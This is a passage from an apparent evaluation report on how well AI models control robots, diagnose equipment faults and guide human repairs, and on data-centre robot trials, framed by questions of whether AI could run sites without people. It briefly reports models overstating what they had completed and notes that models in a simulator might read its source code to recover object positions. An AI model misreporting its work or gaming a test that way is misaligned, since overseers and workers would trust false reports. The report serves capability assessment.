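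The arm had to do kitchen tasks from LIBERO, such as putting a plate on a stove. After every movement, the model received camera images and readings from force sensors in the gripper, then chose the gripper's next movement. Each model made 200 attempts, five on each of 40 tasks. Success rates ranged from zero to 5.5%, and Mythos Preview had the highest. Newer models generally got further before failing and were more likely to reach the right object and grasp it.

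A cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32% on a subset of ten tasks. The model made 50 attempts with the cursor and 50 without, and the difference is too large to put down to chance. The cursor was a red X that the model could move around the picture from the gripper's camera to find out what object lay under it and how far away that object was. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects supplied similar information for the whole picture, but hardly helped. An exact answer about one point seems to have been more useful to the models than another picture to interpret.

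Eleven successes in 200 attempts give a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 10% for the success rate, if the attempts are independent. As with the swapped camera and bin in PhAIL, the interval doesn't account for the effect of an untested change.

### Supervising a trained policy

The arm did much better when the language model worked with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it.

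On the 40 familiar tasks, every language model performed far better with MolmoAct than without it, but worse than MolmoAct alone, because the language models overruled good proposals when supervising MolmoAct. Mythos Preview overruled proposals too often, and as a result scored below the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

Berman and colleagues then created three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete, and gave each language model 36 attempts. On these tasks, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 accepted fewer of MolmoAct's proposals and did slightly better than MolmoAct had alone. Only Mythos Preview succeeded in a substantial share of its attempts. The oldest Claude models accepted proposals about as often as they had on the familiar tasks, which suggests they weren't distinguishing good proposals from bad ones.

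A supervisor for pump repairs would constantly need to decide whether to intervene, leaving the policy alone while the clamps are clean and stepping in when one has seized. The results are an early sign that language models can do this, but 36 attempts on three tasks are too few to reliably estimate how often they succeed.

### Finding the way around a building

A maintenance robot has to reach the right cabinet before it can do any of this. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, tested this kind of ability with a small wheeled robot in an office. The researchers, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real-world settings, chose a robot without arms so that poor manipulation could not affect the score.

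The robot had a camera, a laser scanner and software that mapped the office. A language model controlled it with commands such as driving forward, going to a point on the map, taking a photo or sending a message. Each model tried six tasks, most of them stages in delivering butter to someone, five times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a success rate of 40%. Three people who controlled the same robot through a web page, with the same commands and no advance knowledge of the office, averaged 95%. The robot and its commands were therefore good enough for the tasks, but the models used them badly.

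In one task, the person expecting the butter had moved away from the place marked on the map, and no model noticed in any attempt. In another, the robot had to wait until the person confirmed taking the butter. The models did so in 10% of attempts and people in 67%. In one attempt, Grok 4 announced that the robot had arrived and sent it back to its charger six seconds later. Proceeding without confirmation would be dangerous in a plant, where a technician must confirm that a machine holds no energy before opening it.

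Claude Opus 4.1 completed a multi-stage route in 60% of its attempts, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck. The models kept choosing targets in a straight line, regardless of walls, and the failed moves sometimes happened to carry the robot around the corner.

Nine months later, Berman and colleagues found similar problems with newer models and a robot dog that could already walk. Mythos Preview had the best score on eleven simulated navigation tasks, 54 out of 100. Giving the models the dog's heading in degrees improved every model's score. Practice helped them plan a short route from a map, but neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded on a longer one, even after 20 practice runs.

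Models also had to steer a physical robot dog once round a loop of office corridors using only its camera, and every model failed. Some steered it past a turning, and others turned it too far and sent it back the way it had come. During one walk, Opus 4.6 judged that a bin was out of the way when it was directly ahead, and the dog dragged the bin for a couple of metres. In a separate test, Grok 4.1 Fast sent the dog towards the reflection of its target in a glass door. These were informal trials without a fixed number of attempts, and the dog had no map, so the results are weak evidence of how models would perform with a robot that has good mapping software.

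Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* suggests that the difficulty persisted in the next generation of models. The task was to write software that would let a drone find a person in an office and follow them. In the best of ten simulated runs, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat a solution written by people with AI help on four of the task's five parts, but on average it did so on only three. It never mastered one part, turning videos of the office into an accurate 3D model. A real drone running its software followed people well but flew into a wall where the software had placed a doorway.

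### Results from newer models

GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that got furthest with X2Real's simulated charger, is much better at direct control than the models in *Claude plays robotics*. *VIA* (Hu, Gao et al., 2026) gave it and five other models six simulated table tasks, such as opening a drawer and fitting a square nut onto a peg. Each model made ten attempts at each task in two ways. In one, its commands moved the arm immediately. In the other, it moved a virtual gripper on a picture of the scene until the position looked right, then sent the command to the arm.

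GPT-6 Astra succeeded 93% of the time without the virtual gripper and every time with it. The other models did poorly without it, but with it GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 73% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra 38%. Better interfaces may therefore help weaker models most. *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, CaP-X, for the same pattern. GPT-6 Astra was already close to a perfect score without the virtual gripper, so these tasks can't measure how much it would help that model with harder work.

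Hu and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra control a real mobile robot with one arm. It pulled a lamp's chain, folded a towel, wiped a mark off a table, opened a basket, and moved a toy from a shelf to a drawer when it couldn't see both at once. It succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, which suggests it is at least about 82% reliable on a similar mix of tasks. The robot worked within a room, so these trials didn't repeat the office loop. It was also slow, and Hu and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for anything that moves by itself, such as a ball in flight.

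Models score lower on harder tests. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026), nine general-purpose models controlled real robot arms on six of RoboDojo's tasks. They could manipulate objects in a variety of ways, but not precisely or efficiently enough to finish the tasks within a practical number of actions. Performance doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, which would be almost a fivefold rise over the period. Four months is a short time from which to infer a trend, but results from the spring may already be badly out of date. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), three leading models failed every task in a simulated test of realistic physical work. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on 25 easier tasks, with a success rate of 32%.

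Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRoboCritic*, studied the errors GPT-6 Astra makes when it controls robot arms directly. They had it state the purpose of each action, then used another copy of the model to judge whether the action had worked. Human labellers agreed with 79% of these judgements for 400 of the actions. Agreement rose above 90% when the labellers reviewed the disputed cases, though by then they had read the model's explanation.

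Across 12 benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra almost never acted on the wrong object. Most failures were physical, and bad grasps were the most common kind. The gripper often closed slightly too far to one side or caught only the edge of the object. Half of the successful attempts included at least one failed action that the model later corrected.

That ability to recover matters a great deal in a long job. In the earlier example of a ten-step job, retries would have fixed 76% of the failed steps. GPT-6 Astra recovered from 58% of its failed actions by the end of an attempt, but from only about a third of alignment failures, and more tries didn't close the gap. Fitting a pump to its pipes and motor depends on alignment, so the average rate probably overstates how often the model would recover in that part of the job.

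### Why a test of the model alone falls short

A robot-control score reflects the model, its tools and the robot together. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 456 difficult simulated tasks. With the same robots and tasks, the model solved 34% in Codex, OpenAI's software for letting a model use tools and write code, and 22% in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. Some of the difference may come from the adapter that connects an OpenAI model to Anthropic's software, but an evaluator who had tried only Claude Code would still have underestimated GPT-6 Astra by about a third.

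Computing equipment may matter too. In one task, the models played a simulated football match with two humanoids. When they had a graphics processor and software for training policies, they won three of 12 attempts, each time with a walking policy they had trained. In a version without these, they won none of 12. The two versions differed in other ways, so the processor may not fully explain the difference in results.

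Failing a test that provides only the joint controls is weak evidence that a model can't do a job. A robot dog comes with a walking policy, and someone who buys an arm can download a vision-language-action model. Berman and colleagues similarly argue that safety assessments will understate a model's abilities if they leave out the policies it would have in use. A claim that a model can't change a pump should be based on the best score it could reach with any tools that a user, or the model itself, could realistically obtain.

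A generous test can also overstate what a model would do in a plant. Wang and colleagues measured how much GPT-6 Astra gained from two kinds of help that simulators can give, on the 391 tasks where they could compare them:

| What GPT-6 Astra could use | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The robot's sensors | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited resets | 53% |
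| Sensors, exact state and resets | 68% |
| Full access to the simulator | 77% |

Resets helped more than perfect knowledge of the scene, especially in steps that needed precision. GPT-6 Astra could save its progress before a difficult step and retry from there any number of times. A robot that cross-threads a bolt in a real cabinet can't restore the cabinet to its earlier state. It could get part of the same benefit by practising on a spare pump or in an accurate simulation of the cabinet, so the 53% figure has some relevance to real work. But it would be the wrong figure to quote for a robot working on a damaged pump it had never seen.

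Pausing the simulator also raises scores. On 54 tasks that Wang and colleagues ran both ways, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 when the simulator waited for each command and 17 when it kept running. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 10 with the pauses and 4 without. When the simulator kept running, the models nearly always wrote a program to control the robot, since a program can react far faster than the model that wrote it. The models' slowness, which led Berman and colleagues to pause their simulator, is therefore a weaker barrier than it seems, though it still causes some failures.

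The best elicitation for a physical test would give the model good tools, a capable robot and time to practise, but no help that would be unavailable on site. Evaluators can easily provide such help by accident. When Hu and colleagues gave models general access to files, they found that some might read the simulator's source code to recover the exact positions of the objects, so they blocked this.

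## Tests of fault diagnosis and of AI guidance for human workers

Much of a maintenance job is reading and reasoning. A language model might do that part well without a robot, for example by working out why a pump stopped, looking up its repair history or ordering a new one. It could also tell a person how to do the physical work, such as which valve to close.

### AssetOpsBench

IBM built *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a test of this desk work, from the records of a real data centre. Its 141 questions are mostly about four chillers, which make cold water, and two air-handling units, which cool and circulate air. To answer them, a language model can search 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 records of how parts fail and 4,200 work orders covering 11 years. It does so through four helper programs, one each for sensor data, failure modes, forecasting and work orders.

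Reliability engineers spent 18 months helping to write the questions, some of which are traps. One asks for a forecast of Chiller 9's energy use in a particular week, but the chiller's power reading had been zero for days beforehand. The right answer is that the data can't support a forecast.

A second language model grades each attempt against a description of a good answer. It gives separate scores for finishing the task, finding the right data and checking the result. IBM compared several candidate graders with four human experts on a sample of 40 tasks. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts only 69% of the time. IBM chose Llama 4 Maverick because it agreed with them more closely.

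GPT-4.1 completed 65% of the tasks when it could call one helper at a time and respond to each result, but only 38% when it had to plan every step in advance. Llama 4 Maverick rose from 59% to 66%, the top score, after IBM let the helpers ask clarifying questions. But Llama 4 Maverick also graded the answers, and language models can favour their own, so its one-point lead is weak evidence that it performed best.

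The smaller models did much worse on questions about work orders than on questions about failure modes. Two of them each got 18 of the 22 failure-mode questions right, but of the 36 work-order questions, one got only 2 right and the other 7. Performance also depended on the equipment. On 15 extra questions about compressor faults, the completion rate was 26.7%.

IBM searched 881 logged attempts for types of failure that existing lists had missed. The most common type was poor recovery from an error, with 160 cases. In another 122, the model overstated what it had completed. Such overstatement is especially worrying in maintenance, because workers could put a broken pump back into service after a false report that it had been repaired.

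The models in IBM's main comparison are now old, and how a plant stores its records may matter as much as which model it uses. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, reorganised the records as a graph, a database with explicit links between machines, sensors and faults. GPT-4 then only had to write database queries instead of reading documents, and its score rose from 65% to 82–83%. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru work for the company that develops the graph database, so they have an interest in the result, but a plant's owner could make the same change.

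They also reached 99% without a language model, by writing rules in advance for each kind of question. For 53 of the 139 questions they used, the rules gave an answer without using the graph. A high score on a fixed set of questions can therefore come from the programmers' preparation, as in ARIAC.

Evaluators usually guard against this with hidden questions. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which every team used the same language model. Teams improved the software around the model using 11 public questions, then were tested on 11 hidden ones about unfamiliar types of equipment. On the track for carrying out plans, public and hidden scores had a correlation of −0.13. The team with the highest public score fell from 73% on the public questions to 45% on the hidden ones, while two other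 teams rose from 45% to 64%.

But the leader's fall amounts to three questions out of 11. Only 13 teams had scores on both sets, so a 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5. The public scores may have had some predictive value, but the contest was too small to show it. One scoring component, meant to count for 10%, was also mistakenly scaled from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. Correcting the scale would swap first and second place. More questions would reduce the noise, and *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (2026) describes a program that writes them automatically, starting with power-grid transformers.

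### Choosing what to measure

A model taking AssetOpsBench can choose which records to read, but it can't close a valve and see how the pressure changes. For faults in cloud computing, *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) similarly distinguishes between reasoning over evidence that someone else has collected and deciding what to inspect next.

McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, tested the second skill on a simulated espresso machine with nine possible faults. The model starts with readings from all eight sensors. On each turn it names a fault, chooses one of four actions, such as refilling the tank or warming the boiler, and picks one sensor to read afterwards. The game ends when it names the right fault or after ten turns.

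The best of 12 models at naming the fault first time was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did so in 61% of games. Someone who guessed at random but never repeated a wrong guess would need an average of

$$\frac{1+2+\dots+9}{9} = 5 \text{ turns}.$$

The three most efficient models needed about 1.8 turns. Newer models weren't always better: Claude 5 Sonnet needed 2.3 turns, while the older Claude 4.5 Sonnet needed 1.7. Two small open models did worse than the random guesser, partly because they lost track of what they had already tried. Listing the remaining options in the prompt cut the open models' timeouts to below 8% of games, and an evaluator could easily have missed this simple elicitation step.

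Some faults were much harder to diagnose than others. A dead heating element leaves the boiler cold, and the models found it in 1.5 turns on average. Mineral scale in the water circuit took them 4.2 turns, because they had to reason that scale restricts water flow, which reduces the amount of coffee.

The simulated machine is still easier to diagnose than a real one, because the program immediately shows whether a guess is right and a wrong guess only uses up a turn. In a plant, a technician may have to replace a part to find out whether it was the cause. McCabe and colleagues point out that a mistaken action can also damage the equipment and make the later repair harder.

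A good answer to a diagnostic question depends on how long each repair takes as well as how likely each fault is. In an invented example, a cooling loop has low flow, with a 60% chance that the pump has failed and a 40% chance that the strainer is clogged. Replacing the pump takes four hours and cleaning the strainer takes half an hour. A technician who starts with the pump will spend an average of $4 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 4.2$ hours, while one who starts with the strainer will spend $0.5 + 0.6 \times 4 = 2.9$ hours. The better technician would therefore clean the strainer first, but on a written test that asks for the most likely fault, the correct answer would be "pump".

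Written diagnosis also takes far less work to score. The evaluator has an answer key and can grade thousands of attempts overnight. For a test on real equipment, someone has to create a known fault, get the machine running normally apart from that fault, let the model investigate, and then restore the machine. Past work orders can't serve as an answer key because they record which part a technician replaced, and that part may have been fine.

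### Reading gauges

Many older instruments have no data connection, so a person or a robot has to read them. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) tested 18 models on 2,442 pictures of instruments, about half of them real photographs. An answer counts as correct if it falls within a small range, such as 62 to 66 psi for a pressure gauge that reads 64.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but read only 30% of the real photographs correctly. It nearly always got the unit right but often misjudged the value. Its accuracy was 80% on digital displays, 32% on dials and 4% on instruments that combine several displays, such as some water meters.

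Google's models for robots have since improved quickly on the company's own test. Graesser and Xu (2026) report in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that the new model read 86% of instruments correctly, compared with 23% for its predecessor. Its score rose to 93% when it could zoom in on the picture and run code to calculate where the needle lay between two marks. The jump from 30% to 93% overstates the progress because the two tests use different pictures, but the 23% and 93% scores come from the same test.

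At 93% accuracy, a robot that read 100 gauges on its rounds would misread about seven. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) suggests that when a reading is out of range, the robot could look again from another angle and check the related valve. These checks would catch false alarms, but not a misreading that makes a faulty machine look normal.

Tests that supply chosen photographs also omit the work of getting a usable picture. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) distinguishes missing readings from wrong ones. Glare or blur may prevent any reading, which is inconvenient but safe because the robot can detect that it has no reading. A poor angle or a partly hidden dial may produce a wrong reading, which could conceal a dangerous fault.

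Moving needles add another difficulty. *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families on videos of three simple instruments and found the models too unreliable for safety-critical monitoring. That result may already be out of date, since Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, call the July model a step change in video understanding. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the information sheet for that model, forbids its use where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. The ban would clearly cover checking that a pipe has lost its pressure before someone opens it.

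### AI that instructs people

A model that can diagnose a fault but can't physically fix it could guide a person through the repair. There is little good evidence on how well this works. Project Fetch compared people working with and without Claude, but their task was mainly to program a robot dog. The closest trials of manual work involve cooking, first aid and assembly.

Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, had 12 university students make tea, a sandwich and a dessert, and apply a tourniquet. Each student did each task with no instructions, with written instructions and with an AI system in a headset. The system watched through the headset's camera, gave instructions one step at a time and could interrupt if the student did a step out of order. Bellos and colleagues found that the AI system improved task completion.

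The study was too small to measure the benefit precisely, since 12 students and four tasks allow only 48 first tries, or about 16 for each kind of help. The tasks were also short, with sessions averaging under five minutes. The AI system already had a correct list of steps for each task, whereas working out the right steps is often the hard part of a repair.

Later attempts are less useful because people learn. A study at the research institute Fraunhofer Italia, *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026), has the same problem. Eight employees with no assembly experience completed 70 trials, and the level of guidance (full, partial or none) changed from one trial to the next. Someone who has just assembled the product with full guidance will probably do better on a later unguided trial than they would have without that practice, which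 makes the guidance look less useful than it was.

Guidance can also waste time. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind participants assembled, operated and troubleshot household products using instructions that AI tools had rewritten. Their task accuracy stayed below 50%, and they lost a substantial part of their time to the AI tools' failures. Sighted technicians would catch some of those errors by looking at the part, but a sighted novice could find others, such as steps in the wrong order, just as hard to notice.

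Evidence from working sites is more favourable but less controlled. *Deployed AI Agents for Industrial Asset Management* (Zhou, Patel and Bhattacharyya, 2026) describes IBM software that analyses equipment records. They say site engineers reported diagnosing faults 25% to 40% faster. Such reports can't separate the software's effect from the effects of easier faults or growing experience.

### A trial of guided repair

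A better trial would use real equipment with a known fault, such as a pump cabinet with a clogged strainer that sets off the same alarm as a failed pump. The evaluator would recruit novices and qualified technicians, and randomly assign each person one of three kinds of help: the manual alone, the manual and an AI model that receives video from a head camera, or the manual and an expert on a video call. Each person would do only one repair, so practice on one repair could not help with another.

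The expert serves the same purpose as the teleoperators in RoboDojo. If novices fail even with an expert's advice, the limiting factor is probably their manual skill or the video link. If they succeed with the expert's advice but fail with the model's, the limiting factor is the model.

The main score would be the share of cabinets that people return to service in working order. The evaluator should also record the hours taken, the parts replaced for no reason and the safety checks skipped. A supervisor would step in only to prevent injury or serious damage, and any repair that needed this would count as a failure.

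For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people in each group is about

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates of the two groups. If the model raised novices' success from 30% to 60%, 40 people per group would be enough to detect it. A rise from 60% to 70% would take about 350 per group. The smaller trial would be affordable for an AI company, and a gain too small for it to detect would matter less for safety.

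If novices with a model did as well as technicians, the hired-hands objection would be stronger. An AI system that needed a pump changed could recruit almost anyone near the site, instead of one of a few trained people who might ask questions. Someone would still have to be there, so the work would require less skill but not necessarily fewer people.

It would also not support the claims that AI can work through robots alone, run a site unattended or sustain its own supply chain, because every repair in the trial would include a human intervention. Even an untrained person can notice problems that the model's instructions don't have to mention, such as a thread starting to cross, the smell of burnt insulation, or transport bolts left in. A robot following the same instructions would need its own way to detect them. The model's diagnosis is the part that would carry over to an unattended plant,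 because the fault must be identified correctly whether a person or a robot makes the repair.

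## Field trials in data centres

Software in large data centres is already good at detecting hardware faults and writing work orders, but a person still has to walk to the rack and do the repair. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, a 2024 paper by Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues at Microsoft Research, says that these repairs usually take days, though technicians finish some urgent ones within hours.

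### What technicians do

Many of these repairs concern network links. A link is a cable, often of optical fibre, with a transceiver at each end, which is a small plug-in module that converts between electrical signals and light. When a link fails, or keeps switching between working and losing data, Microsoft's technicians try the cheapest remedy first:

1. Reseat the transceiver: pull it out, wait a few seconds and push it back in.
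2. Clean the transceiver and the ends of the fibres, then inspect them.
3. Replace the transceivers and eventually the cable, which usually means laying new fibre beside and above the racks.
4. Replace the network card or the switch.

Each step is also a diagnostic test, as when a technician cleans a strainer before replacing a pump. If the link fails again soon afterwards, software issues another work order and the technician moves to the next step. Reseating works surprisingly often, because it restarts the transceiver and may improve a corroded contact. A robot that could only reseat transceivers would still take over the usual first visit to a faulty link.

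The later steps are harder. A fast link may have eight fibres in one cable, and the technician has to inspect each for dirt. Reaching the cable can also cause new faults, since moving neighbouring cables may make them lose data. Hong and colleagues give this as one reason operators do little preventive work on this hardware. The results from Microsoft's underwater data centre, where nobody could touch the servers, are consistent with the concern that handling hardware can cause faults.

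Technicians also look after power and cooling. *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems* (2023) counts replacing backup batteries and generators as part of preventive maintenance. It cites an estimate that regular preventive work could avoid 30% to 40% of system timeouts from hardware failures. Most of the robot trials below concern servers and network equipment instead.

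Slow repairs are a bigger problem in AI clusters than in ordinary cloud computing. A spare link for every AI chip would be too expensive, so one broken link can put a significant part of a cluster out of use. Operators therefore have a strong motive to make repair robots work.

### Meta's trials

In August 2026, WIRED described Meta's robot trials, drawing on interviews with current and former workers. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) and other outlets summarised its account. Some of the machines are already in regular use, while others are still on trial:

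| Machine | Job | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving tugger | Moves server racks | In use at several sites |
| Wheeled inventory robot | Tracks equipment | In use at several sites; on trial for finding failures |
| Mechanical finger | Presses a power button on command | In use |
| Two Watney robots, each with two arms | Swap network cables | On trial in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025 |
| Kinova Gen3 arm | Switches servers off and on | On trial |
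| ABB arm on wheels | Reseats components | On trial in New Albany, Ohio |

The machines in regular use carry things, look at things or press one button, while those that plug and unplug things are still on trial. The carts that move racks handle loads of up to 1,500 kg, according to TechRadar's *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks*. This work needs little dexterity, and the same kind of cart already moves racks in warehouses.

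After more than a year of tests, the Watney robots were slower than technicians and still worked under supervision. Slowness alone may not matter much, since a robot that takes an hour over a five-minute job would still finish before a technician who arrives two days later. The supervision matters more, but "supervision" could mean that someone stands nearby in case of an accident or that someone corrects the robot every few minutes.

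Hong and colleagues adapted a scale of automation from self-driving cars, but it does not separate these cases. It runs from Level 0, where technicians do everything, to Level 4, where every repair is autonomous. Level 2 covers both robots that work alone under supervision and robots that people control remotely. Even Level 4 allows people to oversee the work from elsewhere on the site, so a data centre could reach the top of the scale without meeting the definition of unattended operation.

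Hong and colleagues expect Levels 3 and 4 to be easier to reach once robots achieve Level 2. That seems optimistic, because a robot working without a supervisor has to detect almost every error itself, such as a plug that is only half in, which a supervisor can catch at Level 2.

The inventory robots in WIRED's account have greyscale cameras that can't distinguish a red warning light from a green one, so people still have to do some of the checks. A colour camera would presumably fix this, so the failure is poor evidence about AI. The robots also have trouble with corners and loose cables, they spend time recharging, and workers have to move some of them between buildings by hand. Each of those moves is an intervention, but a score for completed inspections would probably not count it.

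Dense cabling is a more serious limit. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots are not equipped for the intensive cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, which run large AI models. Meta has good reason to want robots that can do this work, so its negative judgement carries some weight. However, the judgement applies to the robots Meta has assessed and is not evidence that a better gripper or policy would also fail.

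Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the field had produced "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution". A robot at Altoona might already swap cables well, but Meta has not published the records an outsider would need to verify this.

### The 80% estimate

The most widely repeated figure from these trials comes from an unnamed Meta worker, who told WIRED that a successful cable-swapping robot could eventually take over up to 80% of the workload in some roles. Techstrong IT notes that this was not an official Meta projection. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* turned the estimate into a warning that robots could soon replace 80% of human roles.

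These are very different claims. Suppose a site has 50 technicians, 20 of whom mainly handle cables. If a robot took over 80% of those 20 people's work, it would do the work of 16 people, or 32% of the site's total. The estimate also depends on the robot succeeding, so it measures how much cabling work there is, not how well the Watney robots do it.

A Meta spokesperson replied that the company needs "more workers, not fewer", and Meta has started a programme to train thousands of people a year in electrical, mechanical and plumbing work. This doesn't contradict the worker's estimate. Meta expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to Techstrong IT, and a company building that fast could hire more technicians every year while needing fewer per server. Technician hours per thousand servers would measure dependence on people better than the size of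 the workforce does.

### Google, Microsoft and the patrol robots

Google has released less detail than WIRED obtained about Meta. At an Open Compute Summit, a conference on data-centre hardware, Google vice-president Partha Ranganathan showed a video of robots handling hard drives and other equipment. Data Center Dynamics reports that he saw possible uses in moving racks, monitoring, and repairing equipment. Google is particularly interested in using robots for racks of AI chips, which are much heavier than ordinary racks. Data Center Dynamics did not report success rates, speeds, or whether anyone was steering the robots.

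Microsoft's researchers have described how their robots work but, again, have not reported success rates. One prototype has a narrow gripper that slides between cables, gently parts them and pulls out a single transceiver without pressing on the fibre. A second separates the transceiver from its cable, photographs the fibre ends, cleans any that fail inspection and reconnects the two. The whole process takes a few minutes, and inspecting eight fibres takes less than 30 seconds, which is faster than a well-trained person. If the robot can't get a part clean enough, it requests human help. Hong and colleagues report the speed of the inspection step, which went well, but not how often the robot needs help.

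The hard part is getting through the cables, which are thin and flexible and often overlap and cross. In *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments*, Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues explain that this complicates both seeing and planning. A laboratory test from the chip company Analog Devices gives some idea of what robots can do without that clutter. In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*, He, Laufer and colleagues (2026) built a small copy of a network panel, where an arm had to unplug a fibre cable, brush its end on a cleaning pad and plug it back in. The best policy used one camera on the wrist and another facing the scene. Its combined success rate for grasping and inserting the plug was 76%, compared with 36% for a policy with only the wrist camera.

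Each version had 48 trials, so a 95% interval for the better one runs from roughly 62% to 86%. All the neighbouring ports were empty, partly because the two-finger gripper was too clumsy for a crowded panel. Under the benchmark's rules, a robot fails if it disturbs another cable, but these trials had no neighbouring cables, so the score leaves out the risk that makes this work difficult in a real hall.

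He and colleagues had earlier used conventional software to plug in connectors on a NIST task board. It worked under controlled conditions, but changes in lighting disrupted it, and even a similar connector with a different number of contacts required a lot of reprogramming. Learned policies needed only about 100 human demonstrations for each stage of the cleaning task. This is an advantage in a building with dozens of connector designs, if the policies can become reliable enough.

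Patrol robots avoid the problem because they touch almost nothing. Angelo (2026) reports in *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* that Boston Dynamics has seen a sharp rise in interest from data centres in its four-legged robot Spot. Spot can guard the perimeter, map a site, monitor construction and look for hazards such as puddles and leaks. It costs $175,000 to $300,000, and the company estimates that it pays for itself within two years, which would require savings of about $87,500 to $150,000 a year.

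The estimate comes from the seller and is more about money than the robot's skill. A robot could save that much in guards' wages while missing half the leaks, and a person would still have to fix the ones it found. To judge its inspections, an operator would have to leave puddles along the route and count how many the robot reported and how often it raised a false alarm.

Hong and colleagues would rather use many small, specialised machines for repairs than humanoids. The small machines would share parts, and they are cheaper to make and easier to repair. Hong and colleagues also argue that data centres are poorly suited to human bodies, even though people do the repairs now. Racks can be 2.3 metres tall, with heavy equipment at head height and above. Fingers fit so badly between the plugs that technicians sometimes pull on the cable instead of the plug.

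If they are right, the number of humanoids, which Lee watches as a sign of progress, would be a poor guide to automation in data centres. The choice of robot also affects how far a success would carry over to other work, because a humanoid that could reseat a transceiver might learn to change a pump, while a gripper shaped for transceivers could not.

### Redesigning the building for the robot

Operators can also make the work easier for robots by redesigning the equipment. In September 2025 the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank announced a server rack that needs no manual cabling. According to SoftBank's *Inside Look*, a robot only has to push a server into place, and three connections form automatically. Metal clips on the server grip a bar that supplies power, an optical connector joins the network, and a third connector joins the pipes for liquid cooling. The server sits in an adapter,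 and a floating structure in the rack guides it into line if the robot positions it slightly off target.

Another machine brings the server from storage. A lifting robot then finds the right slot by reading a QR code and measuring its position with a laser. None of this requires a language model or a vision-language-action model.

A simple calculation shows why the guides help. Suppose a robot's sideways error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the connector works if the error is no larger than $d$ in either direction. The chance of success is

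$$P = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, the robot succeeds 38% of the time if the connector tolerates half a millimetre of error, and 99.7% of the time if it tolerates 3 millimetres. (These figures are invented.) The robot is the same in both cases, so an evaluator who saw only the two scores could easily mistake a better connector for a better robot.

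SoftBank's rack is still mostly a plan. SoftBank (2025) said it would test the rack with robots and develop mobile robots and automated forklifts for its Tomakomai data centre in Hokkaido. The building was unfinished in February 2026. A manager estimated that the whole project, including design work, was about 60% to 70% complete, with an opening due by March 2027 (SoftBank, 2026). SoftBank intends to measure how reliable the racks and robots are, and eventually to run data centres without human intervention. These aims are not yet evidence that the rack works at scale.

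Less drastic changes could also help. Hong and colleagues point out that large data centres use tens of transceiver designs. The end that plugs in is standard, but the end a technician grips varies in shape, stiffness and colour. Standardising the grip would simplify the robot's job without requiring a new building. At the other extreme, *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* proposes packaging computers in orbit as cartridges that a machine like a tool changer would swap and test.

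Redesign also moves some of the work elsewhere. After a robot swaps out a faulty server, someone still has to throw it away or open it to find the bad memory module. A site with a full storeroom could put this off for a long time, but a self-sufficient AI population would have to repair the servers or make new ones. The new connectors and guides can break too, and replacing one may be harder than plugging in a cable. Hong and colleagues worry that today's data-centre technicians could simply become robot technicians.

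Redesigning data centres for robots weakens the evidence from both successes and failures. Success at Tomakomai would be little evidence that AI could run existing data centres, which still have their cables. Failure at Altoona would not rule out unattended operation, because a determined owner could design a new hall to suit the robot. Anyone claiming that AI can't run a data centre without people therefore has to specify which kind of data centre they mean.

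SoftBank's manager says that a new data centre on Tomakomai's scale typically takes about five years from concept to completion. Replacing the racks in an existing hall could be much quicker, but it would still involve large orders of unusual equipment that an outside observer might notice.

### The figures that operators don't publish

Operators are well placed to measure how good their robots are, because software already issues a work order for each fault and can detect whether the link recovered. These figures would answer most of the open questions about Meta's trials:

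| Figure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
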